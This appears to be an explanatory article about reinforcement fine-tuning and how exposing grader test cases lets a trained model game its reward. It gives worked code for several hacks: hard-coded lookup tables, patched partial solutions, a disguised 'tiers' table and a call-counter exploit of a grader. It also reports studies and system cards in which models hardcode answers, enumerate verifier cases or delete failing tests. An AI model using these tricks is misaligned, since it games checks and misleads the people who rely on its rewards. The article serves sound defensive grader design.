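# Exposure of Grader Test Cases in Prompts and Training Examples

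## What do the model and the grader each see during reinforcement fine-tuning?

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a general-purpose language model to a particular job. A customer supplies tasks and a program that scores answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company's guide to its hosted version of the method, contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed correct answers. For programming tasks, the scoring program often runs the model's code on test cases, each consisting of an input and the output the customer expects. The customer wants the model to learn the task, but training rewards it for passing the cases. If the model has some way of learning what the cases are, it can pass them by returning the expected outputs for those inputs and still fail on all others. The two main countermeasures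 are to keep some cases hidden from the model and to change the cases during training.

In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the model being trained, which chooses the answers. It receives a prompt and produces a sampled answer, meaning that generation involves chance and the same prompt can yield different answers on different tries. The grader is the customer's program, or a second model, that turns an answer into a number called the reward. OpenAI's API reference defines an epoch as one full cycle through the training dataset.

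Suppose an online shop wants a model to write a function that computes the discount on an order. Orders of $100 or more get 10 percent off. Members get a further 5 percent off orders of any size, and no discount exceeds $50. The shop's grader has ten test cases. Few people would fine-tune a model for a task this small, but its size makes every reward easy to check by hand.

### One training step

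A step begins with a prompt from the dataset. The training system samples several answers to it, which together make up a response group, and the grader scores each one. An update to the model's weights then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the quantity that drives the update for answer i is

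Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

which the literature calls the advantage. The table works this out for a group of four answers to the discount task. It uses two common ways of turning test results into a reward. A fractional reward is the share of test cases passed. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every case passes and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Cases passed | Fractional reward | Advantage (average 0.8) | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage (average 0.25) |
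|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the whole rule | 10 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gives members nothing below $100 | 9 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Leaves out the $50 cap | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Ignores membership | 5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.25 |

The fractional reward still makes the function with the wrong membership rule more likely, because that function scored above the average. The all-or-nothing reward makes only the correct function more likely. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail one because gradual changes in the score help the optimizer find which changes in the answer matter.

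Services differ in how much they disclose about the update. Amazon Bedrock, the hosted model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs* (2026). GRPO uses the advantage described above, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. OpenAI says that it samples several answers per prompt, scores them and applies "policy-gradient updates", a family of methods that includes GRPO, but it does not specify how it compares the answers within a group.

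When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This explains why OpenAI tells customers that the method is of no use if the model already scores at the minimum or maximum. AWS's *Preparing data for RFT on Amazon Nova 2*, a guide for Amazon's own models, gives similar advice. It suggests that a model earning more than 95 percent of the possible reward may not need the training, and that a model earning none should go through supervised fine-tuning first.

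The formula uses only the answers' rewards. A function that returns ten stored outputs, one for each test case, would pass all ten cases. If it replaced the first answer in the table, it would get the same push of +0.2 as the function that computes the discount properly. Special-casing means writing an answer like this, which returns the expected outputs for particular inputs without solving the general task. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Whether the policy can produce such an answer depends on what information it has received about the test cases.

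### The training row

The customer's dataset is a text file with one task per row. For the discount function a row in OpenAI's format could look like this, spread over several lines for legibility:

```json
{
  "messages": [
    {
      "role": "user",
      "content": "Write a Python function discount(total, member) that returns the discount on an order. Orders of $100 or more get 10%. Members get a further 5%. No discount exceeds $50. Reply with code only."
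    }
  ],
  "test_cases": [
    {"input": [40, false],    "expected_output": 0},
    {"input": [40, true],     "expected_output": 2},
    {"input": [99.99, false], "expected_output": 0},
    {"input": [100, false],   "expected_output": 10},
    {"input": [100, true],    "expected_output": 15},
    {"input": [250, false],   "expected_output": 25},
    {"input": [250, true],    "expected_output": 37.5},
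    {"input": [300, true],    "expected_output": 45},
    {"input": [400, true],    "expected_output": 50},
    {"input": [800, false],   "expected_output": 50}
  ]
}
```

The model reads the `messages` field. The grader uses the `test_cases` field, and the customer can choose that field's name and contents. The ten cases are hidden cases because they appear nowhere in the messages and only the grader has access to them. If the customer pasted three of them into the prompt, those three would become visible cases. Cases in any working files that the model can open are also visible cases.

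OpenAI's graders keep the two kinds of information apart by name. As OpenAI explains, a grader can refer to variables in two namespaces. The `item` namespace contains the fields of the dataset row, and the `sample` namespace contains what the model produced. A customer who writes the grader in Python supplies a function with these two as its arguments. For the discount task it could be as short as this:

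```python
def grade(sample, item):
    scope = {}
    exec(sample["output_text"], scope)
    passed = 0
    for case in item["test_cases"]:
        result = scope["discount"](*case["input"])
        if abs(result - case["expected_output"]) < 0.005:
            passed += 1
    return passed / len(item["test_cases"])
```

The second and third lines run the model's code to define the function `discount`. The loop calls it on each input and compares the result, to the nearest cent, with the expected output. The last line returns the fractional reward. If the model's code crashes, the grader raises an exception, and OpenAI's service records a grade of 0.

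Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosted models, uses the same two namespaces. In the sample row in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the messages ask the model to fill in the missing signs in an equation, and a separate `solution` field contains the completed equation. Amazon's format puts the expected result in a `reference_answer` field, and the customer can add other fields. Its grader is a function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. In AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, the Lambda function receives the conversation, including the model's answer, along with the reference answer and any extra fields under `metadata`. Amazon's guide for Nova 2 has a sample row that asks for code to reverse a string, and its `reference_answer` contains a finished solution and four test cases.

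The documentation suggests that the model doesn't receive these extra fields, though it doesn't explicitly guarantee it. AWS's *Prepare data for open-weight models* says that `messages` contains "the input prompt provided to the model" and that the reward function uses `reference_answer` to score the response. Microsoft describes its row as presenting a prompt to the model and including ground truth that a grader can access. These formats would make little sense if the model saw the extra fields too. A model that received the completed equation along with Microsoft's puzzle would have nothing left to solve. So the model reads the test cases only if the customer also copies them into the messages, or into something else that the model can open.

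Besides using the row, a customer could also write test cases into the grader's source code, which OpenAI and Microsoft limit to 256 kilobytes. Their Python graders have no network access, so the cases have to come from the row or the code, or the code has to generate them. Amazon's Lambda functions can call outside services, so a customer who wants to change the cases during training could also get them from there.

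### Which services still offer it

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it notified developers that organizations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start. From 2 July it also shut out organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers can create no new jobs. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because o4-mini is the only model the guide lists as supporting it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions.

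Microsoft was still expanding its reinforcement fine-tuning service in the spring of 2026. In April, Microsoft (2026) opened o4-mini training in more than 13 Azure regions and added new grader models. In May, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to general availability, though by invitation only. Under Microsoft's published schedule, the o4-mini base model retires on 16 October 2026, and new customers can't train it after that. Existing customers can keep training o4-mini until at least 16 April 2027 and running their tuned versions until 16 October 2027. The GPT-5 base model retires on 6 February 2027.

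Amazon's service came later, in December 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) announced it for a single model, Nova 2 Lite. Amazon's documentation now also covers open-weight models. On these schedules, once o4-mini is no longer available on Foundry, Bedrock will be the only one of the three services that a new customer can join without an invitation. Amazon states that training data for Nova 2 follows OpenAI's row format, so a customer who moves between OpenAI and Bedrock keeps the same division between messages and grader fields, and can undo it in the same ways.

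### Three routes of exposure

The most direct way for test cases to reach the model is for the customer to print them in the prompt, and there are good reasons to do so. The prompt in the row above doesn't specify whether `total` is in dollars or cents, or whether `member` is a true/false value or a word such as "yes". "Members get a further 5%" could mean that members get 5 percent off any order, or that they get it only on top of the 10 percent, and so only from $100 upwards. The second answer in the table followed the latter interpretation, which is reasonable, and lost a tenth of its reward as a result. Printing one case, a member's order of $40 with a discount of $2, would clarify the discount rule and show the input format.

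The vendors' advice gives customers a reason to show the model some test cases, though it doesn't mention them. OpenAI says the method works best when experts given only the model's instructions and information would independently reach the same answer. AWS warns that any ambiguity "will mislead the training process" and teach the model unintended behavior. A customer could follow both vendors' advice by writing a fuller specification, but a worked case is quicker to write and harder to misread. This is the main argument for keeping at least some cases visible.

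The grader can run a test case many times even if the case never appears in a prompt. Amazon requires at least 100 training examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred. A developer teaching the model a single function could reach 100 examples by rewording the request 100 times and attaching the same ten test cases to each version. With four answers per prompt and three epochs, the grader would then run each case 1,200 times. This repetition gives the model an opportunity to memorize particular cases or their outputs by storing them in its weights.

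The repetition can also hide a common warning sign. All three services have customers set aside some data for evaluation, and Microsoft says a wide gap between training reward and validation reward may be a sign of reward hacking. If the shop's validation rows contain the same ten cases as its training rows, a policy that has memorized them scores well on both, so the gap doesn't appear.

Hidden test cases still affect the reward, so the update passes some information about them to the policy. Suppose two functions differ only in whether they give a discount on an order of exactly $100. The function that gives the discount passes all ten cases, while the other fails two and scores 0.8. The update moves the policy towards giving the discount at exactly $100, even though the policy never reads those two cases.

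OpenAI's guide has an example that relies on this effect. It trains a model to answer questions about the security practices of a fictional company. Each sample row gives the model only a question, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. The company's policy document is in the grader's instructions, so the model can learn about the company only from its rewards. The customer in that example wants the model to learn what the document says, whereas the customer in the discount task wants it to learn the rule and not the ten particular answers. The reward does not distinguish between the two. Even if the cases are kept out of the prompt, the model can still learn the answers through the reward, because the reward has to depend on the cases to measure whether the function works.

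## How does a model earn reward from test cases printed in its prompt?

Suppose the shop adds three of its ten test cases to the prompt, to show the input format and to settle whether members get their 5 percent on small orders:

```
Examples:
discount(40, True) = 2
discount(100, False) = 10
discount(400, True) = 50
```

The model can now pass three cases without computing a discount. It can write such an answer in several ways, which differ in how much reward they earn and how hard they are to spot in the code.

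### Forms of special-casing

The plainest form is a lookup table:

```python
def discount(total, member):
    known = {(40, True): 2, (100, False): 10, (400, True): 50}
    return known.get((total, member), -1)
```

The function returns the printed output for each printed input and −1 for every other order. It needs a fallback number because crashing on an unknown order would score 0 for the whole answer. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, classes such code as a hardcoded expectation, which means code containing literal values that match what the tests expect.

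Special-casing can also sit inside code that does most of the work. The next function misreads the rule and gives members nothing on orders under $100. Its first two lines then patch the one printed case that would expose the mistake:

```python
def discount(total, member):
    if total == 40 and member:
        return 2
    rate = 0
    if total >= 100:
        rate = 0.15 if member else 0.10
    return min(total * rate, 50)
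```

A member who orders $60 of goods still gets no discount. *TestJack* uses the term "input special-casing" for if-statements that check for the exact inputs the tests use. It rates both this and hardcoding as high severity when they affect behavior the task requires.

If the shop prints all ten cases, the model can arrange them so that they look like a pricing rule:

```python
def discount(total, member):
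    tiers = {40: (0, 2), 99.99: (0, 0), 100: (10, 15), 250: (25, 37.5),
             300: (0, 45), 400: (0, 50), 800: (50, 0)}
    standard, for_members = tiers.get(total, (0, 0))
    return for_members if member else standard
```

Each entry in `tiers` matches a single order total rather than a price band, despite the name. This function passes all ten cases but gives no discount on an order of $101.

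A loosely related form appears when a test expects an error. If one of the shop's tests expected a negative total to raise a particular type of error, a function could wrap all its code in one handler that turns any failure into that type, and pass without ever checking for a negative total. *TestJack* calls this verifier-shape mimicry.

Other cases are harder to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, uses the broad category "visible-test overfitting" for code specialized to sample inputs, expected strings, file paths or the names of test data. In one example, from the PHP date library Carbon, a coding agent added a condition that checks whether the library's conversion factors differ from their defaults, because a visible test changes them. The condition contains no value copied from the test, and it might be what the library needs. *The Verification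 Horizon* claims only that the patch may overfit.

### How much reward each form earns

With three of the ten cases printed, the lookup table earns 0.3 under a fractional reward and 0 under an all-or-nothing reward. With all ten printed, a ten-entry lookup table earns 1 under both. The table below adds some variations. The two patched functions have a special branch for each printed case they would otherwise fail.

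| Answer | 3 printed, fractional | 3 printed, all-or-nothing | 10 printed, fractional | 10 printed, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, otherwise −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No $50 cap, patched | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing for members below $100, patched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the lookup's fallback from −1 to 0 lets it pass two more cases, because two of the hidden cases are small orders by non-members, who get no discount. Its score is then 0.5, the same as that of the function in the earlier table that ignored membership but otherwise computed the discount correctly.

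The all-or-nothing reward is zero for the lookups if they fail any hidden case. It is also zero for the function without a cap, which returns $80 instead of $50 for the hidden $800 order. But the function that gives members nothing below $100 gets full reward. Only one of the ten cases, the $40 order, tests what a member gets on a small order, and the shop has printed it, so none of the seven hidden cases exposes the mistake. Against a patched partial solution, the number of hidden cases therefore matters less than what they cover.

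### What one update does with a lookup

Now let the shop print all ten cases, and suppose that the policy samples eight answers. One follows the whole rule, two are lookups and five fail with a reward of 0. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives

average = 3/8 = 0.375

standard deviation = √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484

normalized advantage of each winner = (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29

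normalized advantage of each failure = (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The general solution and the group's two lookups each get an upward push of +1.29, so special-casing receives two-thirds of the total.

Suppose a simplified policy chooses among only three kinds of answer: general solutions, lookups and failures. Each kind has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to the summed advantages of the answers of that kind. Those sums are +1.29 for general solutions, +2.58 for lookups and −3.87 for failures. Lookups started out twice as common as general solutions, and the step makes them more than twice as common. In a real language model, different answers share the same weights, so the change is less predictable, but the reward still doesn't favor general solutions over lookups.

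Once no answers fail, every answer earns 1 and the learning stops. If half the answers are lookups by then, the reward does not reduce that share.

Random grading errors would do less damage, because an error that favors a wrong answer on one attempt may count against it on the next. A lookup benefits from a consistent error, because a wrong program that passes a weak test suite passes it on every attempt (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026).

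An update can strengthen a lookup only if the policy has sampled one. The discount rule is easy enough that a capable model might never write a lookup for it. Lookups are more likely to become common on tasks where the policy rarely finds a real solution.

### Partial credit makes special-casing pay more often

OpenAI advises preferring a smooth score over a pass/fail one. On hard tasks, this lets the model learn from answers that are partly right. Suppose that only 2 percent of the policy's answers pass all ten cases. The chance that a group of eight answers contains none that pass is 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent, and with an all-or-nothing reward the model would learn nothing from those groups.

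A fractional reward lets the model learn from lookups when some of the cases are visible. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one lookup of the three printed cases and seven answers that earn 0. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the lookup also earns 0, so it isn't reinforced. Under a fractional reward, it earns 0.3, and its normalized advantage is about +2.65. A correct function that was the only success in its group would be reinforced just as strongly, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward.

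Training reinforces lookups less when the group contains a better answer. If the group has one general solution, two lookups at 0.3 and five failures, the solution gets an advantage of +2.44 and each lookup gets +0.30. As the policy improves and the group average rises above 0.3, the lookups' advantage turns negative and training starts to remove them. A patched partial solution lasts longer. The function without a cap earns 0.8 on its own and 0.9 with a branch for the printed $400 order, so a fractional reward favors the patched version over the unpatched one even when most answers in the group are nearly right.

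A customer who wants to keep some partial credit could reduce it by raising the fraction to a power. OpenAI lets customers do this in the formula that combines graders or in a Python grader. The fourth power turns 0.3 into about 0.008 and 0.9 into about 0.66. In the group with one solution, two lookups and five failures, this lowers each lookup's advantage from +0.30 to −0.36. It doesn't change the advantage of a lookup that is the only answer with any reward, which stays at +2.65.

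OpenAI recommends smooth scores and warns about reward hacking in the same list of tips. It tells customers to make the grading system hard to exploit, but doesn't mention that partial credit can make it easier to exploit. The choice between partial credit and pass/fail depends on how many of the grading cases the customer has printed in the prompt. If all of them are there, a program that looks up the printed answers earns full reward under either scheme. If most are hidden, pass/fail keeps a simple lookup from earning reward, but may leave a weak policy with almost nothing to learn from.

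### An experiment in which every test case is visible

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task that resembles the discount task with all ten cases printed. They gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, including attributes such as color, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. A program called a verifier checks the rule on the same labeled trains that appear in the prompt.

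In the simplest puzzle, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. These are two possible answers:

```
General rule:   eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
Shortcut:       eastbound(train0).
```

The first line means that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The second only states that train0 is eastbound, which was already in the prompt. A verifier that checks only whether the labels are correct accepts both. The researchers call this kind of checking extensional verification.

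Helff and colleagues tell the two answers apart by renaming the trains and cars. The verifier copies the puzzle and gives every train and car a new name, so train0 might become t1 and car0 might become c1, but keeps colors and other attributes the same. It then runs the model's original answer on the copy. "Has a red car" still picks out the right train, but a statement about train0 now refers to nothing. They count an answer as a shortcut if it gets every label right in the original puzzle but not in the renamed one. They call the second check isomorphic verification because the two puzzles have the same logical structure.

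The check works because the names are arbitrary. Changing an order from $40 to $70 in the discount function's tests would change the correct discount, so the shop would need new inputs and a reliable way to compute their expected outputs. Renaming also misses some enumerations. A rule that listed each eastbound train by its combination of car colors and lengths would still pass after the names changed, even if it were no more general than a list.

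#### Shortcuts by model, difficulty and reasoning effort

The benchmark, SLR-Bench, has 1,000 puzzles, with 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. Each model answered each puzzle once. The table shows some of the models. The share solved is the average accuracy across the four tiers, counting only answers that pass the renaming check.

| Model | Solved with a general rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 |
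|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 80% | 84 | 59 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47% | 368 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 39% | 13 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 | 0 |

(For GPT-5-mini at high effort, the paper's text gives 84 shortcuts, but its counts for the four tiers add up to 83.)

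Together, the models took 40 shortcuts on the easier ten of the benchmark's twenty difficulty levels and 458 on the harder ten. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, accounts for most of these, but GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern. At high effort, all but one of GPT-5-mini's shortcuts came in the harder half.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text the model generates before it answers. GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use some of the extra computation to find ways to exploit the verifier. But it also solved roughly 250 more puzzles with a general rule at high effort than at low, about three times the increase in shortcuts.

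The way the model failed changed more sharply. At low effort it left about 450 puzzles unsolved and used a shortcut on none of them. At medium effort it used a shortcut on about 10 percent of the unsolved puzzles, and at high effort on about 41 percent. This fits the researchers' view that the model falls back on shortcuts when it can't find a rule. It also fits the way reward is assigned, since a shortcut can add the most reward when the model would otherwise get 0.

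Some of the shortcuts were open and others were disguised. On one puzzle, GPT-5-mini listed ten trains as eastbound. On another, GPT-5 wrote its list in the syntax of a rule: a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or another named car, and so on through the list. This is the train puzzle's version of the `tiers` function. Helff and colleagues see the disguise as a possible sign that training pressure encourages models to hide what they are doing. A less worrying explanation is that the task asks for a rule, so the model put its list into the requested format. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's reasoning, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

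#### Does the training cause it?

The researchers connect shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers during training. Reinforcement fine-tuning with a Python grader is a form of RLVR. None of the models that they class as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut, but neither did two models trained with it, OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training as OLMo-3 32B, produced 13 shortcuts. The classification of OpenAI's models is also partly guesswork, and the paper marks those models' training methods as presumed.

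A pair of training runs provides better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, on the puzzles about trains for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in the verifier that supplied the reward. One used extensional verification and the other used the renaming check. In both runs, they tracked the reward the answers would have earned under each verifier, out of a maximum of 10.

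In the run with extensional verification, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the score under renaming leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. The model was earning increasing reward for answers that depended on the names in the prompt. In the run with the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

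The runs differed only in the verifier, so this is direct evidence that rewarding a model on test cases it can see may teach it to enumerate them. Anyone watching only the training reward in the first run would have seen steady progress.

However, the evidence is limited to one run per verifier, on a fairly small model and a single type of puzzle. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to other kinds of reasoning or to larger models. Countdown-Code, a training environment based on an arithmetic puzzle, offers a second setting for such tests. The train puzzles are also an extreme case, because all the test cases are visible and the prompt doesn't state the rule. The shop's prompt states the rule in words, which makes an honest solution much easier to find. The experiment also didn't vary the share of visible cases, so it can't show how much special-casing would result from printing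 three cases out of ten.

Helff and colleagues used the open-source training software for the Olmo models on 64 of their own or borrowed GPUs for about 48 hours. Neither run used a hosted fine-tuning service, where jobs may be much shorter. If the shop trained on 100 examples for three epochs with one prompt per step, it would run 300 steps, or fewer with several prompts per step. Step counts aren't directly comparable between systems, but a short job might end before a model like Olmo discovered the shortcut. But a hosted job may also start with a model that has already learned it. GPT-5, which Microsoft's invited customers can fine-tune, gave four such answers in the benchmark before any customer had trained it.

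### What developers report about their own models

Developers' system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release, give some idea of how often models cheat on tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, defined two kinds of reward hacking in code. As quoted by Taucher (2025) in a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant, hard-coding meant writing solutions that directly output the expected values, and special-casing meant writing solutions that were not general enough in order to pass tests. According to the card, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to do both. Figures from early copies of the card should be used carefully, because Anthropic (2025) corrected its results for a set of impossible coding tasks that September.

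Anthropic continued its tests on impossible tasks in 2026. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0 percent when the prompt told it not to. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0 and 37.5 percent. An instruction can therefore reduce cheating without eliminating it. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would cheat on ordinary tasks, since an impossible problem offers no honest way to pass. ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark, also makes tasks impossible by giving models tests that contradict the task description.

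Anthropic also looks for cheating in its own training records and has found models interfering with tests. In the Mythos Preview card, it reports that the model sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying problem. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Claude Opus 5 and again found some instances of the model editing or deleting tests to pass. In others, the model tried to satisfy the grading criteria it inferred instead of doing the requested task. Anthropic lists these behaviors without giving rates.

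Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes in a large family of coding environments. For earlier models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, the rate was between 0.12 and 0.44 percent. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of these earlier models, every model tried to cheat in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes.

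Special-casing could be common even when the rate on this measure is low. Anthropic counted an episode only if the model tried to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, which include test cases printed in the prompt. A model that copied all ten of the shop's cases into a lookup table would earn full reward without meeting the classifier's definition.

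## Can a model learn test cases that it is never shown?

If the prompt contains none of the grader's test cases, the model can't copy them, but it can still guess the expected outputs or learn them from its rewards. Both are easier when the cases are few or predictable, and learning from rewards gets easier each time the grader reuses the same cases.

Two of Amazon's sample rows show how predictable hidden test cases can be. AWS's *RFT evaluation* documents a ready-made grader, `prime_code`, which runs a model's Python code on test cases. In one row, the task is to write a function that returns the sum of two numbers. The tests are 3 + 5, 10 + (−2) and 0 + 0, with expected outputs 8, 8 and 0, so a function that always returns 8 passes two of the three. In the other row, the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is even. The inputs are 4, 7, 0 and −2, with expected outputs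 True, False, True and True, so a function that always returns True passes three of the four.

| Task | Best constant answer | Its fractional reward | A wrong rule that passes every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a and b | 8 | 0.67 | Return 0 if a is 0, otherwise 8 |
| Is n even? | True | 0.75 | Return True if n is less than 5 |
| Order discount | 0 or 50 | 0.20 | No obvious one |

AWS doesn't specify whether `prime_code` gives partial credit. The rows only show the format, and a customer would probably write more cases. Still, a customer who wrote cases in the same style and used a fractional reward would give most of the reward to code that ignores its input. An all-or-nothing reward gives the constant answers nothing, but it gives full reward to the wrong rules in the last column, which only more cases or better-chosen ones would expose.

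Adding cases doesn't fully solve the problem for yes/no tasks. At least half the cases must have the same right output, True or False, so always giving that output earns at least half of a fractional reward. A customer could give 0 for any score that a constant answer can reach, but in both of Amazon's rows, that would leave a reward only for passing every case.

### Learning outputs from the reward

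In some tasks, the model gives the answer itself instead of writing a program, as in OpenAI's example about a fictional company's security practices and a similar AWS row whose reference answer contains "No". The policy can learn such an answer without computing anything from an input, because a lucky guess earns the reward and so becomes more likely.

Longer answers take more guesses to find. Suppose the shop asks which of ten products are on sale but gives the model no information about them. The grader has the correct list of ten yes/no outputs, which is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and a failure rules out only the list guessed.

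A fractional reward reveals much more. If changing one output from "yes" to "no" raises the reward by 0.1, "no" is correct, and if it lowers the reward, "yes" is correct. A systematic search could find all ten correct outputs in ten tries by scoring one list, changing nine of its outputs one at a time, and working out the tenth from the first score.

Even a small training job allows more tries than that. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, a best-practices post from April 2026, suggests 6 to 12 epochs for smaller datasets and 3 to 6 for larger ones. With 6 epochs and 16 answers per prompt, the model gets 96 tries at each row. The limits in AWS's *RFTHyperParameters*, 50 epochs and 16 answers per prompt, would allow 800. Under an all-or-nothing reward, blind guessing has about a 9 percent chance of finding the list at least once in 96 tries, and about a 54 percent chance in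 800.

Training doesn't search one output at a time, though. The policy writes all 16 lists before it learns any of their scores, so with 6 epochs it gets only six chances to adjust its answers to this row. Comparing the lists within a group makes up for some of this. Suppose the policy starts by choosing "yes" or "no" at random for each product, and half the lists in a group have the right output for the first product. Those eight lists score 0.1 higher on average than the other eight, but luck on the other nine products blurs the difference:

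spread of scores from the other nine outputs = √(9 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.15

standard error of the difference between the two averages = 0.15 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.075

The true difference is 1.33 times the standard error, so the update pushes the first output in the right direction about nine times in ten, and the same is true of the other nine outputs. How far each update moves the policy depends on the learning rate, and six updates may not be enough to learn the list. But a fractional reward can teach the policy hidden outputs even if the policy never guesses the whole list.

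### Guessing and recognizing inputs

The discount function is harder to game in this way. The grader calls it with an order, and the code has to identify that order to return its stored output. Since the policy never reads the hidden inputs, it has to guess which orders to write branches for. A branch for an order of $273.40 would match none of the shop's cases and have no effect on the reward. An order of exactly $100 is much easier to guess, because the prompt gives $100 as the threshold and programmers often test thresholds. AWS recommends including edge cases such as zero, negative numbers and empty inputs, which help catch mistakes in the code but are also among the easiest inputs to guess.

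The grader in the running example has a flaw that makes guessing inputs unnecessary. It loads the model's code once and then calls `discount` on the ten cases in the same order every time. A function could therefore count its calls and ignore the orders:

```python
calls = 0

def discount(total, member):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return [0, 2, 0, 10, 15, 25, 37.5, 45, 50, 50][calls - 1]
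```

The policy would still need far more tries to find the ten amounts than to find ten yes/no outputs. But for a function that returns True or False, a counter would make the hidden outputs as easy to search as the list of products on sale. The shop could prevent this by shuffling the cases or reloading the code for each one. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which trains a model on short Python problems, runs each unit test separately during training. This defeats a counter if each run starts the code afresh.

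A model may also know test cases from before fine-tuning. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) reported early evidence from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and HackerRank, a website with programming exercises. The researchers gave Codex only the first sentence of each problem. In 88 problems, this sentence didn't say what the program should do, but Codex still wrote the full, valid solution to 33 of them, with the right input and output formats. The researchers also changed the task in 20 problems, for instance by asking for the product of numbers instead of the sum. Codex failed 17 of these, often by writing the solution to the original problem.

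A model that can reproduce a public problem's solution and formats from one sentence may well have memorized the sample cases published with it, although Codex is an old model and the study concerned solutions rather than test cases. This is a risk for customers who borrow exercises from public sites. The shop's own discount rule is unlikely to be in any model's earlier training data, but similar rules with similar round numbers probably are.

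*X-Coder* (2026) provides more recent figures for a model trained with a fractional reward. Researchers read 700 of its answers to 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems. They found 56 answers that hard-coded memorized sample inputs and outputs, and four that gave a constant or similarly trivial guess. Of these 60 answers, 59 failed the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm. The model therefore tried such shortcuts in about 9 percent of the answers, but they contributed almost nothing to its benchmark score. The inspection didn't cover training problems, where a fractional reward would have given credit for any shortcut that passed some of the tests.

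### What open training recipes filter out

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCoder*, trained DeepCoder-14B, an open coding model from the Agentica project and the company Together AI. They reported that problems with few hidden tests tended to encourage reward hacking, in which the model recognized common test cases and printed memorized answers. They therefore dropped every problem with fewer than five tests. This is a practical observation from a training team, without figures for how often the model printed memorized answers.

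The filter was one of several precautions. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team also removed duplicate problems and problems whose reference solutions failed their own tests, which left about 24,000. An answer earned a reward only if it passed all 15 of a problem's most challenging tests, meaning those with the longest inputs. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the all-or-nothing reward was meant to stop the model from printing memorized answers to public tests. Using the longest inputs probably helps too, because a model is less likely to guess or remember a list of a thousand numbers than a short one.

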